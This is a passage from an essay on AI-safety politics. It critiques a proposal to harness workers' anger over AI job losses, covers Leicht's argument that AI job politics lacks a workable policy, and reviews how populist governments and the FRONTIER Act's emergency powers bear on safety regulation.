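Compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI could reduce the anger that the Oslo plan depends on, as assistance for workers displaced by trade seems to have done. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that help could prevent mobilisation. They suggest that in the short run it might make sense to support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, because "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

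They admit this is ethically dubious but think it is more acceptable than exploiting accidents. Society generally lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But the plan aims to stop AI before most of those benefits arrive, so they cannot easily justify it. Letting a firm automate is also morally different from opposing unemployment benefits to make the people it dismisses angrier.

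The plan also has a practical problem, because people who had encouraged automation would not be credible leaders of a revolt against it. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that some safety advocates speed up automation while others organise the workers. They acknowledge that the plan could defeat itself if the public found out. A union that learned its allies had worked against its members would probably end the alliance.

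Compensation might not end the backlash. Jacobs's survey suggests that money would not satisfy everyone, and someone can accept a generous payment and still want independent tests of frontier models. If safety rules are as broadly popular as polls suggest, advocates can campaign for them without relying on workers' suffering.

### Political demand without a policy

Even a large and angry movement might not know what to ask for. Leicht's *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy* argues that politicians want to act on AI job losses but have no good policy to adopt. He finds no existing idea that a mainstream politician would happily introduce as a bill tomorrow.

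A basic income would pay people's bills but leave them with little power over a government that no longer needed their work. Sam Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of computing power means little to most voters. Keeping humans involved in important decisions could slow the economy, and AI labs are already building systems that work independently. Barriers to using AI would allow more time to adapt, but firms would try to avoid them, and countries with fewer barriers might gain an advantage.

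Leicht expects politicians to fill the gap with proposals they already had. Allies of unions could copy the limits on automation at American ports, opponents of monopolies could break up partnerships between AI and technology companies, and supporters of tariffs could demand more tariffs. He fears that people who understand frontier AI will then lose influence because they have nothing politically useful to offer.

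This is a serious problem for Sterri and Skjelbred, who assume that safety advocates can decide what an angry movement demands. The safety bills of 2026 partly address this, since a politician who wants to attack AI companies can now support audits or a ban without drafting a new bill. But these bills offer little to an accountant whose employer has replaced her with existing software. The FRONTIER Act would not affect her employer, and a ban on superintelligence would probably leave the software in place.

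Leicht suggests combining ideas that are too weak alone, and supporting industries that could employ displaced workers. The March moratorium bill was such a combination, because it made both job protection and safety review conditions for building again. Combining the two gives supporters of each a reason to support the other, but it also gives opponents of either a reason to vote against the whole bill. That may be why the FRONTIER Act's sponsors separated the two subjects.

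### How a populist government might use safety rules

Job losses could also bring to power a government that weakens the institutions safety rules depend on. Sterri and Skjelbred list an authoritarian backlash among the risks of their own plan. The best evidence on what populists do in office comes from *Populist Leaders and the Economy* by Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023). They defined populists as leaders who made a conflict between the people and the elites central to their politics, and identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020. They compared each leader's country with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no populist leader.

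Fifteen years after populists took power, income per person was about 10% lower than a comparison predicted it would have been without them. Populist rule also tended to bring more trade barriers, less economic stability and weaker checks on the government, including courts and a free press. AI auditors and safety regulators would need protection from political pressure, as courts and the press do.

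The findings only partly apply to AI. None of these governments had to oversee frontier models, and the study did not measure how populists treat technical regulators. Countries often elect populists during a crisis, which makes it hard to separate the leader's effect from the crisis's. A populist could also favour strict rules, as Steve Bannon does. Earlier job losses usually moved votes by only a few percentage points. The study is a reason to write safety laws that can survive a hostile government, but it cannot show how likely AI job losses are to bring one to power.

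The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. The Secretary must consult the official in charge of AI security but can ignore the advice. No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, unless a company made a constitutional claim. A president could therefore use a provisional order to stop a laboratory's work for up to 45 days as punishment for criticising him.

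The bill has some protections against this kind of abuse. The Secretary must state the basis for each order and send a copy to Congress within three days, and a court can overturn a final order. The bill protects much less against a Secretary who refuses to act. It would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk could refer it to the Secretary but could not stop the model. Congress could reduce this danger by making a verifier's warning automatically trigger a short halt, with a quick appeal for the company.
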